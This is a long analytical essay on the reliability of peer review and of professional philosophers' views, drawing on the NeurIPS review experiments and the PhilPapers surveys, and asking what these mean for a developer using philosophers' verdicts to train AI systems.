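The clearest evidence about the noise in reviewing comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew the other's verdict. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) gives the results for 166 papers:

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
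|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepts** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejects** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 26% of the papers, and the figure is this low mostly because both rejected so many. Each rejected about half of what the other accepted. If each had picked a quarter of the papers at random, it would have rejected three quarters of the other's choices, so the committees were about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement on which papers to accept. Their kappa works out at 0.33, which is consistent with this. These figures compare whole committees, each with several reviewers, so individual reviewers would probably agree less.

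NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was about five times bigger. Two committees each reviewed the same 882 papers, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed about 23% of them. As in the first experiment, about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the organisers had rerun the process.

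Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, attributed half of the variation in the 2014 scores to the reviewers' subjective opinions. If the other half comes from differences between the papers, a single score has a reliability of 0.5 and the average of three scores has a reliability of 0.75. Because many papers lie close to the borderline, two committees this reliable would still reject more than a third of each other's choices if scores follow a bell curve and each committee picks the top quarter by average score.

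Committees agree on a smaller share of the papers they accept when they are more selective, as Beygelzimer and colleagues' analysis also suggests. Suppose the two committees' overall assessments were as closely related as in 2014, but each could accept only 2% of papers, as the journal *Ethics* did. On the same bell-curve assumption, each would reject about four fifths of the other's choices. Philosophy editors desk-reject papers and ask for revisions, so the calculation is only an illustration. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't read much into the difference between a paper that a top journal accepted and one that it narrowly turned down.

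Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. The scores of accepted papers had no correlation with citations, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Citations measure influence better than they measure quality, and accepted papers may have been too similar for any correlation to show. Still, we would expect this pattern if reviewers can recognise weak papers but can't rank strong ones. That would be a problem for anyone who hopes to use philosophers' verdicts to improve AI systems that already write competently.

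### Whether disagreement is a fault

Carole Lee, the philosopher who worked with Schunn, argued in 2012 that low agreement need not mean that referees are doing badly. An editor may choose two referees because they know about different parts of a paper, and it would then be odd to complain that their reports differ. Referees with the same expertise can also reasonably disagree. Lee drew on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who held that scientists share values such as accuracy and simplicity but interpret and weigh them differently. She thought researchers still had to find out how much of the disagreement between referees is reasonable in these ways.

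Some evidence suggests that referees differ because they notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 separate criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in Nature and its sister journals. Only about 3% of the criticisms overlapped between two human reviewers of the same paper. Two reviewers could therefore give opposite verdicts even if everything in both reports was correct. AI reviewers overlapped much more with each other, at 21%, but they made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, so their greater agreement did not mean they were more accurate.

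Even if Lee's argument excuses the referees, it doesn't give the developer a usable score. A historian of philosophy might give a paper on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view of promises 40 out of 100 because it misreads Hume, while a moral philosopher gives it 80 because it has an excellent argument about promising. Both may be right. Their average is 60, the same as for a paper they both consider mediocre, and a reward model trained on the average would have no way of learning that the first paper needs a better reading of Hume. If the developer adds a second historian who agrees with the first, the average falls to 53 because history now counts for more of the score.

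More reviewers would not solve this. In *Revolt of the reviewers*, Oliver (2016) argues that sociology journals ask for too many reviews when the real problem is that sociologists do not agree on their standards. In the computer simulations in *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?*, the average reader would judge most accepted papers to be below the journal's standard because standards differed. The simulated journals chose papers better when an editor used desk rejection and did not simply count the referees' votes. That practice also makes journal records so misleading about agreement, so a journal can choose papers well and still produce poor data for the developer.

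Instead of averaging their scores, the developer could ask the historian and the moral philosopher to each score the parts they know about. That would help if referees disagree mainly because they weigh the parts differently. But this cannot be the only reason they disagree, because the physics reviewers in *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality* had a correlation of only 0.40 on rigour alone.

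Brad Wray (2025), in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat*, replies to the critics differently. He thinks they pay too much attention to agreement, because peer review is effective at finding mistakes. Two referees can disagree often and still catch most mistakes between them. If each has an even chance of spotting a fatal mistake, independently of the other, at least one will spot it 75% of the time, but they will disagree about half of the papers that contain such a mistake.

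This works only if the editor acts on the one report that found the mistake. Suppose one referee finds a fatal flaw and gives a paper 20, while the other misses it and gives 80. A developer who averages the scores gets 50 and loses the most useful information in the reports, the flaw itself. She would do better to have another philosopher check the reported flaw.

It is less clear that much of the disagreement arises because one referee misses a serious mistake that another catches. The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 accepted a paper reviewed by two committees if either committee wanted it, unless they found a fatal flaw. The committees disagreed about roughly 200 papers, and the organisers rejected only four of these for a fatal flaw. They may have counted only very serious flaws as fatal. But if missed mistakes explained most of the disagreements, we would expect more than four such rejections.

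Wray's defence is also about science, and mistakes are harder to identify in philosophy. One commenter on the Journal of Philosophy figures complained that a trained philosopher can always find something objectionable in a paper. Another gave the example of "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", W. V. Quine's famous attack on the distinction between statements true by meaning and statements true because of facts. The commenter thought it was sloppy in many ways and found it hard to imagine a journal accepting it now, but also thought its perspective was different from that of earlier work. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran said he would like to think that as a referee he would have told Quine to shorten the first four sections, because the fifth was the eye-opening one. If a developer penalised every answer in which some philosopher found a flaw, the system might learn to write papers that are hard to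 object to, and it would probably not produce another paper like "Two Dogmas".

### Journals that select by philosophical approach

Referees can also agree because the journal has already excluded those who would disagree. Katzav and Vaesen (2017) argue in *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy* that this has happened in philosophy. Part of their evidence is the history of the prestigious journal *Mind*. They examine how its editorial policies changed in the twentieth century under G. E. Moore and Gilbert Ryle, both leading analytic philosophers, and conclude that its peer review favoured some philosophical approaches over others. They think current journals do this too.

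Many journals now hide the author's name from the referees, and Ergo also hides it from the area editor who handles the paper. This can prevent editors from favouring a famous author or a friend. Removing the name doesn't hide the paper's approach, which is usually obvious from the first page.

The historical evidence about Mind cannot show how its present editors choose papers, but some journals state their preferences. Timin quoted the Journal of Philosophy's website, which says that the journal focuses on the analytic tradition, does not publish primarily historical papers, and is not currently considering experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and experiments. Journals have to specialise, but a developer who treated this one's rejections as evidence of poor quality would mark down whole areas of philosophy that the editors never meant to judge.

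Katzav and Vaesen accept that mainstream philosophers largely agree about how to do philosophy. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy*, they argue that this agreement is not a good reason to prefer mainstream standards, because no approach has been shown to answer substantive philosophical questions reliably. They want journals to relax their acceptance standards and be less restrictive about who decides what enters the debate.

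An analytic philosopher may be right to reply that some approaches are worse than others, and that a journal which treated them all as equal would publish a lot of bad work. But the agreement of the journal's referees wouldn't support her view, since the journal chose them partly because they share its standards.

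## How philosophers' answers are spread across the big questions

Two large surveys are a better guide to what philosophers in general think than journal referees' verdicts, because editors choose the referees. PhilPapers, an online database of philosophical writing, asked professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020 for their views on questions such as whether God exists and whether people have free will. An AI system rewarded for reaching the conclusions philosophers consider correct would learn roughly the answers they gave in these surveys.

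### Who answered, and how

Bourget and Chalmers invited all 1,972 regular faculty members at 99 leading departments to take their first survey, and 931 (47%) completed it (*What Do Philosophers Believe?*, 2013). Nearly all the departments were in English-speaking countries, and they were strong in analytic philosophy. For the second survey, they invited 7,685 philosophers from a much wider range of departments, and 1,785 (23%) took part (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). Outside the main English-speaking countries, they invited only people who had published in English. About 80% of the respondents called themselves analytic.

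The response rate was 23%, so the people who answered could differ from those who didn't. Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the 2020 results to match the gender and specialisms of everyone they had invited, and few answers moved by more than three percentage points. That is reassuring, but reweighting can't correct for unrecorded differences. For example, philosophers who think multiple-choice questions are a poor way to do philosophy were probably less likely to respond.

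The questions consist of short labels, such as "Free will: compatibilism, no free will, or libertarianism?" in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*. Respondents can accept one of the views or lean toward it. They can also give another response, such as that they are undecided, that the question is too unclear, or that there is no fact of the matter.

The published percentages combine those who accept a view with those who only lean toward it, which hides large differences in confidence. In 2009, 73% of respondents chose atheism and 62% accepted it outright. While 40% chose contextualism, the view that whether someone counts as "knowing" something depends on the context, only 12% accepted it outright. A developer who just asks philosophers to choose between two answers will record a firm conviction and a slight inclination in the same way.

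### From near-consensus to an even split

These are the 2020 results for eight of the main questions. They leave out anyone who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough.

| Question | Largest camp | Rivals | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| External world | Non-sceptical realism 79.5% | Idealism 6.6%, scepticism 5.4% | 9.8% |
| Science | Scientific realism 72.4% | Anti-realism 15.0% | 12.8% |
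| God | Atheism 66.9% | Theism 18.9% | 14.0% |
| Moral facts | Moral realism 62.1% | Anti-realism 26.1% | 11.8% |
| Free will | Compatibilism 59.2% | Libertarianism 18.8%, no free will 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Mind | Physicalism 51.9% | Non-physicalism 32.1% | 15.9% |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 39.0% | One box 31.2% | 30.2% |
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics 37.0% | Deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6% | 18.2% |

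Nearly all philosophers think that there is a world outside our minds and that we can know about it. A clear majority also accept compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Libertarians (the word has nothing to do with politics here) think that we have free will, but that we couldn't have it if earlier causes determined everything we do.

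The last two questions divide philosophers much more evenly. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has already set up two boxes, and you can take both or only the second. The first contains a thousand dollars. The second contains a million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Some philosophers would take both, because the contents are already fixed and taking both always yields a thousand dollars more. Others would take only the second, because people who do that nearly always get a million. In normative ethics, consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists start from duties, and virtue ethicists start from good character.

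Two respondents picked at random from those who took a side would agree 76% of the time about the external world but only 51% of the time about Newcomb's problem. If both had chosen their answers to Newcomb's problem at random, they would agree 50% of the time.

An essay in the magazine The Point objects that much of the best philosophy challenges the question instead of answering it. One of its examples is Cora Diamond's "Eating Meat and Eating People". Diamond is clearly troubled by the eating of animals, but her main claim is that the familiar arguments against it are mistaken about what is at stake. The survey's question is whether eating animals is permissible, and none of the three main answers would capture that claim. A developer who graded only conclusions would have the same difficulty with her paper.

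The 2009 results give the objection some support. Specialists rejected the choice between the main answers slightly more often than other philosophers (15.4% compared with 12.2%). Among specialists, 38.8% rejected the choice between empiricism and rationalism about knowledge.

### How many philosophers can be right

If the possible answers to a question exclude one another, at most one camp can be right, so the share of philosophers who are right can't be larger than the largest camp. On free will, the largest camp is the compatibilists, who make up 59.2% of respondents, or 66% of those who chose one of the three views. If libertarianism is true, 18.8% of respondents are right.

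On Newcomb's problem, at most 39.0% of respondents can be right, though many of the others were undecided rather than wrong. Of the 752 who took a side, 418 chose two boxes, so at most 56% of them are right. A developer who rewarded an AI for agreeing with a randomly chosen philosopher from this group would reward the wrong choice at least 44% of the time.

This limit is stricter than the earlier one, which was based on disagreement between two judges. Two random philosophers from this group would disagree 49% of the time, which alone would allow an average accuracy of up to 75%. But the same answer is right for every pair, so the group's average accuracy can't exceed the share who chose the more popular answer.

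Normative ethics is the only one of the eight questions where many respondents endorsed more than one view, so its percentages add up to about 118%. A philosopher might think, for example, that duties determine how we should act and virtues determine how we should judge people. If these views are compatible, members of several camps could be right, and together they could make up more than 37% of respondents. If the views exclude one another, at most 25% of respondents chose only the right view, because the most common sole choice was virtue ethics, at 25%.

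On the other seven questions, the largest camp includes about 62% of respondents on average, so even if the largest camp were always right, the average respondent would answer only about 62% of these questions correctly. If some of the questions have no right answer, as some philosophers believe about ethics, these limits don't measure accuracy.

### Should outsiders trust philosophy?

Jason Brennan uses disagreement of this kind to argue against studying philosophy to find the truth. His 2010 paper *Scepticism about Philosophy* imagines someone who has no opinion on most philosophical questions and wants to avoid false beliefs as much as she wants true ones. She sees that intelligent, careful philosophers still reach incompatible conclusions. If she uses the same methods, she will probably reach false conclusions too, so Brennan thinks she would do better to stay undecided. An AI system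 trained to reach philosophers' conclusions would be in much the same position.

A philosopher could reply that reasonable people can disagree, so she needn't give up her view just because her colleagues reject it. Brennan thinks this might excuse philosophers who already have views, but gives a newcomer no reason to adopt one. *You Can't Trust a Philosopher* (2010) considers someone who dismisses her colleagues' disagreement because most philosophers are unreliable on the issue. She can't easily make an exception for herself, since she is a philosopher too.

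The survey alone can't establish Brennan's conclusion that philosophy is more likely than not to lead to false beliefs. On six of the eight questions, more than half of respondents chose the same answer. If those majorities are right, a newcomer who ended up with a typical view would be right more often than not. But the labels are broad. Two compatibilists may have quite different theories of what freedom is, so the share of philosophers with the right theory could be much smaller than the share with the right label.

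*unreliable philosophy* (2012), a blog post prompted by Brennan's paper, considers three responses. There may be no better alternative to doing philosophy as well as we can, finding true answers may not be philosophy's most important goal, and it may be a mistake to assess the reliability of philosophy as a whole. The second response had some support among respondents in 2020. Asked for philosophy's most important aim, 56% chose understanding and 42% chose truth or knowledge, with some choosing both. A system could help people understand the arguments about free will without knowing which side is right, but a developer with that goal should reward it for explaining the arguments well rather than for agreeing with the majority.

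Another reply is that the survey makes philosophers seem more divided than they are, because they rarely discuss what they already agree on. Bourget and Chalmers chose widely discussed topics that suited multiple-choice questions rather than a random sample of philosophical claims. In *Extensive philosophical agreement and progress*, Frances argues that philosophers agree about plenty of substantive things, such as reasons for and against various views, elementary truths about basic concepts, and heavily qualified "if... then" claims. For example, compatibilists and libertarians can agree that if freedom requires that our choices have no prior causes, and all our choices have prior causes, then nobody is free. According to Daily Nous' *progress in philosophy* page, Frances has also listed 200 facts that he says virtually all philosophers know and other people don't.

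The 2020 survey did include a few easy questions. Asked which groups include conscious beings, 95% of respondents accepted adult humans and only two rejected them. Frances is probably right that a wider sample of claims would show far more agreement. But this is of limited help to the developer, because she needs philosophers most for questions that are still open. Smith (2024) also points out in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* that agreement on false answers would not be progress, so we still have to ask whether philosophers' agreement is a reliable sign of truth.

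### Whether specialists do better

A developer's most useful reply would be that the surveys mix experts with amateurs. Few philosophers have studied Newcomb's problem closely, and a developer could hire those who have. These 2020 figures, which leave out "other" answers, show that specialists differ from other philosophers in more than how confident they are.

| Answer | Specialists | Other philosophers |
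|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | 77% | 54% |
| Scientific realism | 77% | 84% |
| Classical logic | 54% | 73% |
| Contextualism about knowledge | 50% | 71% |
| Theism | 78% | 17% |

If specialists were more accurate, we would generally expect them to agree more than other philosophers do. Decision theorists fit this pattern, with a much larger majority for taking both boxes. But logicians are more divided than other philosophers about whether classical logic, the standard system taught to students, is correct. Logicians could still be the better judges, because other philosophers may agree on classical logic mainly out of habit, having learned it as students.

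Philosophers of religion are the most extreme case. Among those who took a side, 78% of these specialists believe that God exists, while 83% of other philosophers believe that God does not. One group must be mostly wrong, and the developer's choice of judges would largely determine which answer her system learned.

The specialists' greater knowledge of the arguments isn't enough reason to side with them. Someone who already believes in God has an obvious reason to spend a career on the philosophy of religion, and an atheist may prefer to work on something else. The high rate of theism could therefore predate the specialists' study of the arguments. The survey asked people for their views only after they had specialised, so it can't separate this explanation from the possibility that the arguments persuaded them. Bourget and Chalmers see a case for giving specialists extra weight where specialising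 influenced their views rather than the reverse, but they stress that their data don't show which came first.

Self-selection seems less likely to explain decision theorists' answers to Newcomb's problem. Few people are likely to become decision theorists because they already want to take both boxes. Their studies probably changed some minds, but we can't tell whether a good argument persuaded them or they adopted a theory their teachers happened to favour.

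*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that philosophers are very reluctant to take other experts' word for things, and that some even consider it anti-philosophical. In many sciences, by contrast, people outside a specialism accept what the specialists have found, so a survey of the whole profession would mostly repeat expert opinion. A developer can't assume that a general panel of philosophers has already absorbed what specialists know.

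### What changed between 2009 and 2020

The published figures for theism, 14.6% in the first survey and 18.9% eleven years later, are not directly comparable. The second survey included many more departments, made it easier to endorse several answers, and left out people who skipped a question or did not know the issue. For a fairer comparison, Bourget and Chalmers took 100 departments similar to the original 99 and counted the answers as they had in 2009. They also looked separately at people who had answered both surveys.

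| Answer | Similar departments, 2009 → 2020 | Same people, 2009 → 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Theism | 14.6% → 12.5% | 10.1% → 10.7% |
| A priori knowledge exists | 71.1% → 74.8% | 73.9% → 71.5% |
| Switch in the trolley problem | 68.2% → 66.2% | 74.8% → 67.4% |
| There is no free will | 12.2% → 10.0% | 14.8% → 9.5% |
| Classical logic | 51.6% → 39.8% | 52.5% → 44.5% |

Theism became slightly less common in similar departments and barely changed among philosophers who took both surveys, so its apparent rise came from whom Bourget and Chalmers surveyed and how they counted. Belief in a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't depend on experience) rose in the departments but fell slightly among philosophers who took both surveys. Younger philosophers who had not taken the first survey probably account for much of that difference.

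The largest shift among philosophers who took both surveys was on the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Some of them may have changed their minds after more thought, but the 2020 survey also added a question about pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people, which may have influenced their answers.

Support for classical logic fell sharply, but support for non-classical logic rose by only 1.6 points in similar departments. Most of the lost support went to "other", which the new format probably encouraged. Bourget and Chalmers therefore measure changes by comparing each answer with the average for all the listed answers. Non-classical logic was 18.1 points below that average in 2009 and 11.4 points below it in 2020. They call this a swing of 6.7 points, the second largest they found in these departments.

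Among philosophers who answered both surveys, most swings were under two points, which Bourget and Chalmers take as support for the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. But these are net changes, so if 20 theists had become atheists and 20 atheists had become theists, the swing would be zero.

Small shifts in opinion can change which answer is more popular. In 2009, respondents in these departments favoured an objective view of aesthetic value over a subjective one by 41.0% to 34.5%. In 2020, they favoured the subjective view by 38.1% to 37.8%. A developer who rewarded the more popular answer would have trained a 2009 system to call aesthetic value objective and a 2020 system to call it subjective, although philosophers in 2020 were almost evenly split.

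### Views that come in packages

Philosophers' answers to different questions are correlated. In 2009, philosophers who thought the mind was not purely physical were more likely to be libertarians about free will, and so were theists, each with a correlation of about 0.39. Bourget and Chalmers used principal component analysis, which summarises many answers with a few underlying dimensions, and found seven dimensions. The first, which they called anti-naturalism, combines theism, libertarian free will, a non-physical mind and a rejection of naturalism, the view that philosophy should take its picture of the world from science.

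"What Do Philosophers Believe?" concluded from the 2009 PhilPapers survey that five underlying dimensions seemed to determine much of a philosopher's position. The 2020 results suggest a looser structure. The two most important dimensions accounted for 12.3% and 8.8% of the variation in answers, and whether someone was a theist explained only 3.5% of the variation in their other answers. Answers also correlate weakly with the country where a philosopher took their PhD.

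A panel with too many naturalists would therefore tend to lean the same way on God, free will and the mind, so asking about all three would not give the developer three independent checks on the panel. But real philosophers are much less uniform than the imaginary schools described earlier, whose members voted together on every question, and a naturalist's view of free will is still hard to predict.

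### Guessing what colleagues think

In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers also ran a "metasurvey", which asked philosophers to predict the results of the main survey. The respondents included 216 people from the target departments. Their predictions can be checked against the actual results, which is rare for philosophers' judgments, so we can see what kinds of error they made. The table again leaves out "other" answers.

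| Answer | Average prediction | Actual result | Average size of one person's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | 60.0% | 59.6% | 15.7 points |
| Moral realism | 52.9% | 67.0% | 17.4 points |
| Scientific realism | 67.0% | 86.6% | 20.3 points |
| Analytic-synthetic distinction exists | 50.0% | 70.6% | 23.2 points |
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 67.7% | 45.7% | 24.4 points |

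On Newcomb's problem, the typical prediction was wrong by about 16 points, but some people guessed too high and others too low, so the average of all the predictions was almost exactly right. On aesthetic value, nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction. The typical prediction was wrong by 24 points and the average by 22, so asking more philosophers would hardly have helped.

Across all the questions, philosophers' predictions were typically off by about 15 points, and on four questions philosophers as a group predicted the wrong leading view. On average they underestimated the popularity of their own views by 2.5 points, so they weren't simply assuming that everyone agreed with them.

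These mistakes can affect how philosophers judge each other's work. Bourget and Chalmers argue that whether a view counts as received wisdom probably depends less on how many philosophers hold it than on how many they think hold it. Their example is the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked in "Two Dogmas". Philosophers expected an even split, but 71% of those who took a side accepted the distinction. A judge who accepts it might still mark down an essay for relying on it without argument, because she thinks most of her colleagues have given it up. If enough judges did this, a reward model would learn to penalise a view that most of the judges hold.

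The metasurvey is also a reason for caution about asking referees whether most other experts would share their verdict, and about methods that use people's predictions of each other's answers, such as the "surprisingly popular" rule. Philosophers may be better at predicting their colleagues' reactions to a particular essay than at guessing how many of them are moral realists. A developer can test this by showing the essay to those colleagues and comparing their verdicts with the predictions.

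## How training, advisors and temperament shape philosophers' views

The Oxford political philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted the analytic-synthetic distinction, between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most Harvard students rejected it. Quine, who taught at Harvard, had attacked the distinction in "Two Dogmas". *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), a blog post on the case, points out that Cohen trained at Oxford and believed in the distinction, but could have gone to Harvard and ended up on Quine's side.

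Cohen came to this problem through politics. In his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he says he had a strongly political upbringing instead of a religious one, and that both kinds produce intense belief in things other people think are false.

He was giving his impression of his contemporaries and had not surveyed them. If he was right about the pattern, students who already doubted the distinction may have gone to Harvard to work with Quine. Others may have changed their minds there because they heard better arguments, or because they wanted to fit in. Any of these explanations would be a problem for a developer, because whether a judge accepted an essay that relies on the distinction would depend partly on which of the two universities the judge came from.

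### Where philosophers took their PhDs

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked respondents which university awarded their doctorate, but the published correlations group universities by region. These are the largest correlations for each region, though those for several other views are close to the American figure.

| Region of PhD | View | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Knowledge has no analysis | 0.20 |
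| Canada | Knowledge is justified true belief | 0.16 |
| Oceania | Humean view of practical reason | 0.16 |
| Rest of Europe | Race is social | −0.15 |
| United States | Race is social | 0.14 |

The British result seems to reflect the influence of particular teachers. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of the view that knowledge can't be broken down into simpler parts such as belief and truth, taught at Oxford for many years. But the survey can't show whether he or his colleagues persuaded anyone.

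A correlation of 0.20 means that region accounts for about 4% of the variation in answers. Bourget and Chalmers point out that this can still be a noticeable difference. In 2009, the correlation between naturalism and non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments don't express beliefs, was also about 0.20, and 70% of non-cognitivists were naturalists, compared with 52% of cognitivists. Bourget and Chalmers propose no underlying causes for correlations of 0.1 or 0.2, which they say many people consider too weak to reveal any.

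Where philosophers trained is also hard to separate from where they grew up, because many people study in their own country. In 2009, an American PhD and American nationality had the same average correlation with philosophers' views, 0.091. The averages for year of birth (0.089) and gender (0.087) were almost as high. In 2020, theism correlated at 0.15 with American nationality, 0.12 with an American PhD and 0.10 with a job at an American university. The differences are small, but they are what we would expect if graduate school affected belief in God less than growing up in a fairly religious country.

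The 2009 results weakly resemble Cohen's pattern, although they group philosophers by where they worked rather than where they trained. Philosophers at British universities were more likely to accept the analytic-synthetic distinction (a correlation of 0.115), and those at American universities were more likely to reject it (0.085). If we leave out "other" answers and count the rest as yes or no, these correlations imply that roughly 80% of philosophers in Britain and two thirds of those in the United States accepted the distinction, so most philosophers in both countries held the Oxford view. Even if location explained the whole gap, moving everyone from one country to the other would have produced a net change in only about one answer in seven.

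That is much less dramatic than Cohen's contrast, but country is a crude measure of training. If one famous philosopher dominates discussion in a department, the effect on its students could be large and still not show up in a national average.

Philosophers of different nationalities may also have trained in the same place. Of the roughly 1,200 respondents in 2020 whose country of PhD is known, 68% earned it in the United States and 13% in the United Kingdom, but only 52% of those who gave a nationality were American. The comparison is rough because about 30% of respondents gave no usable answer about their PhD, but it suggests that many philosophers from other countries trained at American universities. A developer who recruited one philosopher from each of ten countries might still get several from the same few departments. She would have to ask them where they studied and with whom.

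### Advisors and their students

Neither PhilPapers survey asked who had supervised a respondent's doctorate. PhilPapers' breakdown of everyone who took the 2009 survey, including students and members of the public, lists only the country of the PhD institution.

Jason Brennan, who argued that outsiders should be sceptical about philosophy, has also suggested that advisors strongly influence their students' views. A critic found this implausible and asked why he hadn't cited a study. Brennan replied in *Advisor Influence vs Reliability* (2020) that he didn't know of one. He thought that students and advisors clearly tend to agree, but that it was hard to know how much of this is because students choose advisors who already share their views and how much is because advisors change their students' minds.

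A study could separate the two by following the same students for several years:

1. Ask applicants for their views before they choose a department.
2. Assign some of the new students to supervisors by lottery.
3. Ask the same questions at graduation and again some years later, and include people who have left philosophy.

Suppose students who choose their own supervisors agree with them on 75% of yes/no questions at graduation. If they already agreed on 75% before they arrived, their choice of supervisor could explain all of the agreement. Suppose also that students assigned to supervisors by lottery agreed with them on 50% of questions at first and 65% at graduation. The supervisors' influence might explain the 15-point rise, but the students might also have moved towards views that most philosophers hold. Researchers could check this by testing whether each student also came to agree more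 with supervisors she was not assigned to.

Hiring can also make advisors look influential, so the study should include people who left philosophy. Brennan reports a political theorist's remark that advisors write stronger letters and work harder for students who share their views. Suppose ten of an advisor's 20 students agree with her, and none of the 20 ever changes their mind. If six of the ten who agree get jobs but only three of the others do, two thirds of her former students in the profession will share her view.

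Brennan argues that philosophers should be less confident in their views whether selection or influence explains the match. If selection explains it, students formed their views while they were still bad at philosophy, and their training mostly taught them to defend what they already believed. If influence explains it, they hold their views largely because of who happened to train them. They were under social pressure to agree and probably heard better arguments for the local view than against it.

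The argument about selection seems too strong. A student might choose an advisor because the advisor's arguments are good, and if they aren't, years of work on the subject would give her many chances to find out. Still, a developer should be careful about treating skill in defending a view as evidence that the view is right. If ten philosophers adopted a view as undergraduates and then trained with people who shared it, they would all be good at answering objections to it, whether or not it was true.

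Influence can also be healthy, as when an advisor shows her student a decisive objection. The lottery study couldn't distinguish this from social pressure, because both would make students agree more with their supervisors. Researchers could partly separate the two by giving every student the best arguments on both sides. If the students' views still followed their supervisors', unequal exposure to arguments would be a less likely explanation.

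### Religion, politics and temperament

In 1907 the philosopher and psychologist William James claimed that a philosopher's temperament biases him more strongly than the impersonal reasons he gives for his conclusions. He contrasted "tender-minded" philosophers, who tend to be optimistic and religious and to believe in free will, with "tough-minded" ones, who tend to be pessimistic and irreligious and to go by facts.

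Yaden and Anderson tested a version of this idea in *The psychology of philosophy* (2021). They asked 314 academic philosophers, most of them professors, the 30 questions from the first PhilPapers survey, along with questions on topics including personality, mental health, politics and life experiences. Before collecting the data, they predicted that agreeable and conscientious philosophers would be more likely to hold a group of anti-naturalist views that tend to go together, such as theism and the belief that the mind is not physical. Neither trait correlated significantly with the group of views as a whole.

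In a wider search, the researchers compared each trait with 70 possible views. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, three or four of these comparisons would pass by chance even if the trait were unrelated to every view, so they used a much stricter threshold. No correlation with age, gender, ethnicity, income, relationship status, academic rank, place of work or any of the five standard personality traits passed it.

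With 314 people, however, a correlation had to reach about 0.19 to count as statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.15, a study of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, the largest correlations with gender and year of birth were both about 0.15, so the two sets of results are compatible. Yaden and Anderson's findings are good evidence against large demographic effects, but they don't rule out small ones. The study also tested for effects of where philosophers worked, not where they had trained, so it provides little evidence about the effects of graduate school.

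Some other correlations did pass:

| Trait | View | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Life-changing religious experience | Theism | 0.63 |
| Right-leaning politics | Theism | 0.32 |
| Right-leaning politics | Libertarian free will | 0.30 |
| Interest in numbers | Virtue ethics | −0.25 |
| Satisfaction with life | No free will | −0.24 |
| Interest in numbers | Consequentialism | 0.22 |
| Use of psychedelics | Moral realism | −0.21 |

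We can't tell from these figures what caused what. Unhappy philosophers might find it easier to believe that nobody has free will, or holding that belief might make philosophers unhappy. Yaden and Anderson acknowledge that the largest correlation is partly built into the question, because a person who already believes in God is more likely to describe an experience as religious.

The size of the correlations matters to a developer choosing judges, even if the causes are unclear. Religious experience and politics predict some of a philosopher's answers much better than the region of their PhD does. About 84% of Yaden and Anderson's sample were politically left of centre, so a panel recruited from similar philosophers would probably have few judges on the right, even if its members came from many countries. This could affect the panel's judgments about free will as well as taxation.

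Byrd (2023), in *Great Minds do not Think Alike*, studied the habit of checking answers that come quickly to mind, a habit we might expect philosophers to share. Psychologists measure it with puzzles such as how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. Most people first think of 100 minutes, but the right answer is five. Byrd's two studies had 1,299 participants in total, including philosophers and laypeople. Those who did better on such tests were more likely to be atheists and to accept harming one person as a means of saving others in trolley problems.

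Most of the correlations between reflection and philosophical views disappeared when Byrd controlled for numerical ability, open-mindedness, personality, philosophical training, age and gender. Such controls are needed because, for example, studying philosophy might make people both better at the puzzles and more likely to be atheists. Puzzle scores would then correlate with atheism even if reflection had no effect on belief in God. But if reflective people are more likely to study philosophy, and their studies then change their views, controlling for training would hide part of reflection's effect.

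Three correlations remained: less reflective participants were more likely to believe in God, and more reflective ones were more likely to think that science reveals the fundamental nature of the world and that a name such as "Santa" need not refer to anything real. Yaden and Anderson, who studied only philosophers, found almost no correlation between scores on a short reflection test and the anti-naturalist set of views that includes theism. Byrd's sample mixed philosophers with laypeople, which may explain some of the difference. It would be a mistake to treat the puzzle scores as evidence for atheism, because a person can be good at catching arithmetical mistakes without being good at judging arguments about God.

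For *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) sent philosophers of religion an anonymous questionnaire asking why they had specialised in the subject, what they believed, whether their religious beliefs had changed, and how those beliefs related to their work. She concluded that factors such as upbringing and education definitely influence their philosophical views.

The replies help identify kinds of influence but are a poor guide to how strong they are. De Cruz expects that her respondents underreported them, because people can't notice everything that affects them and philosophers like to think that arguments guide their views. She also recruited volunteers through a mailing list and blogs, and people with a striking story may have been more likely to answer. A philosopher who honestly says that her religious childhood led to her present views still can't know what she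 would have believed without it.

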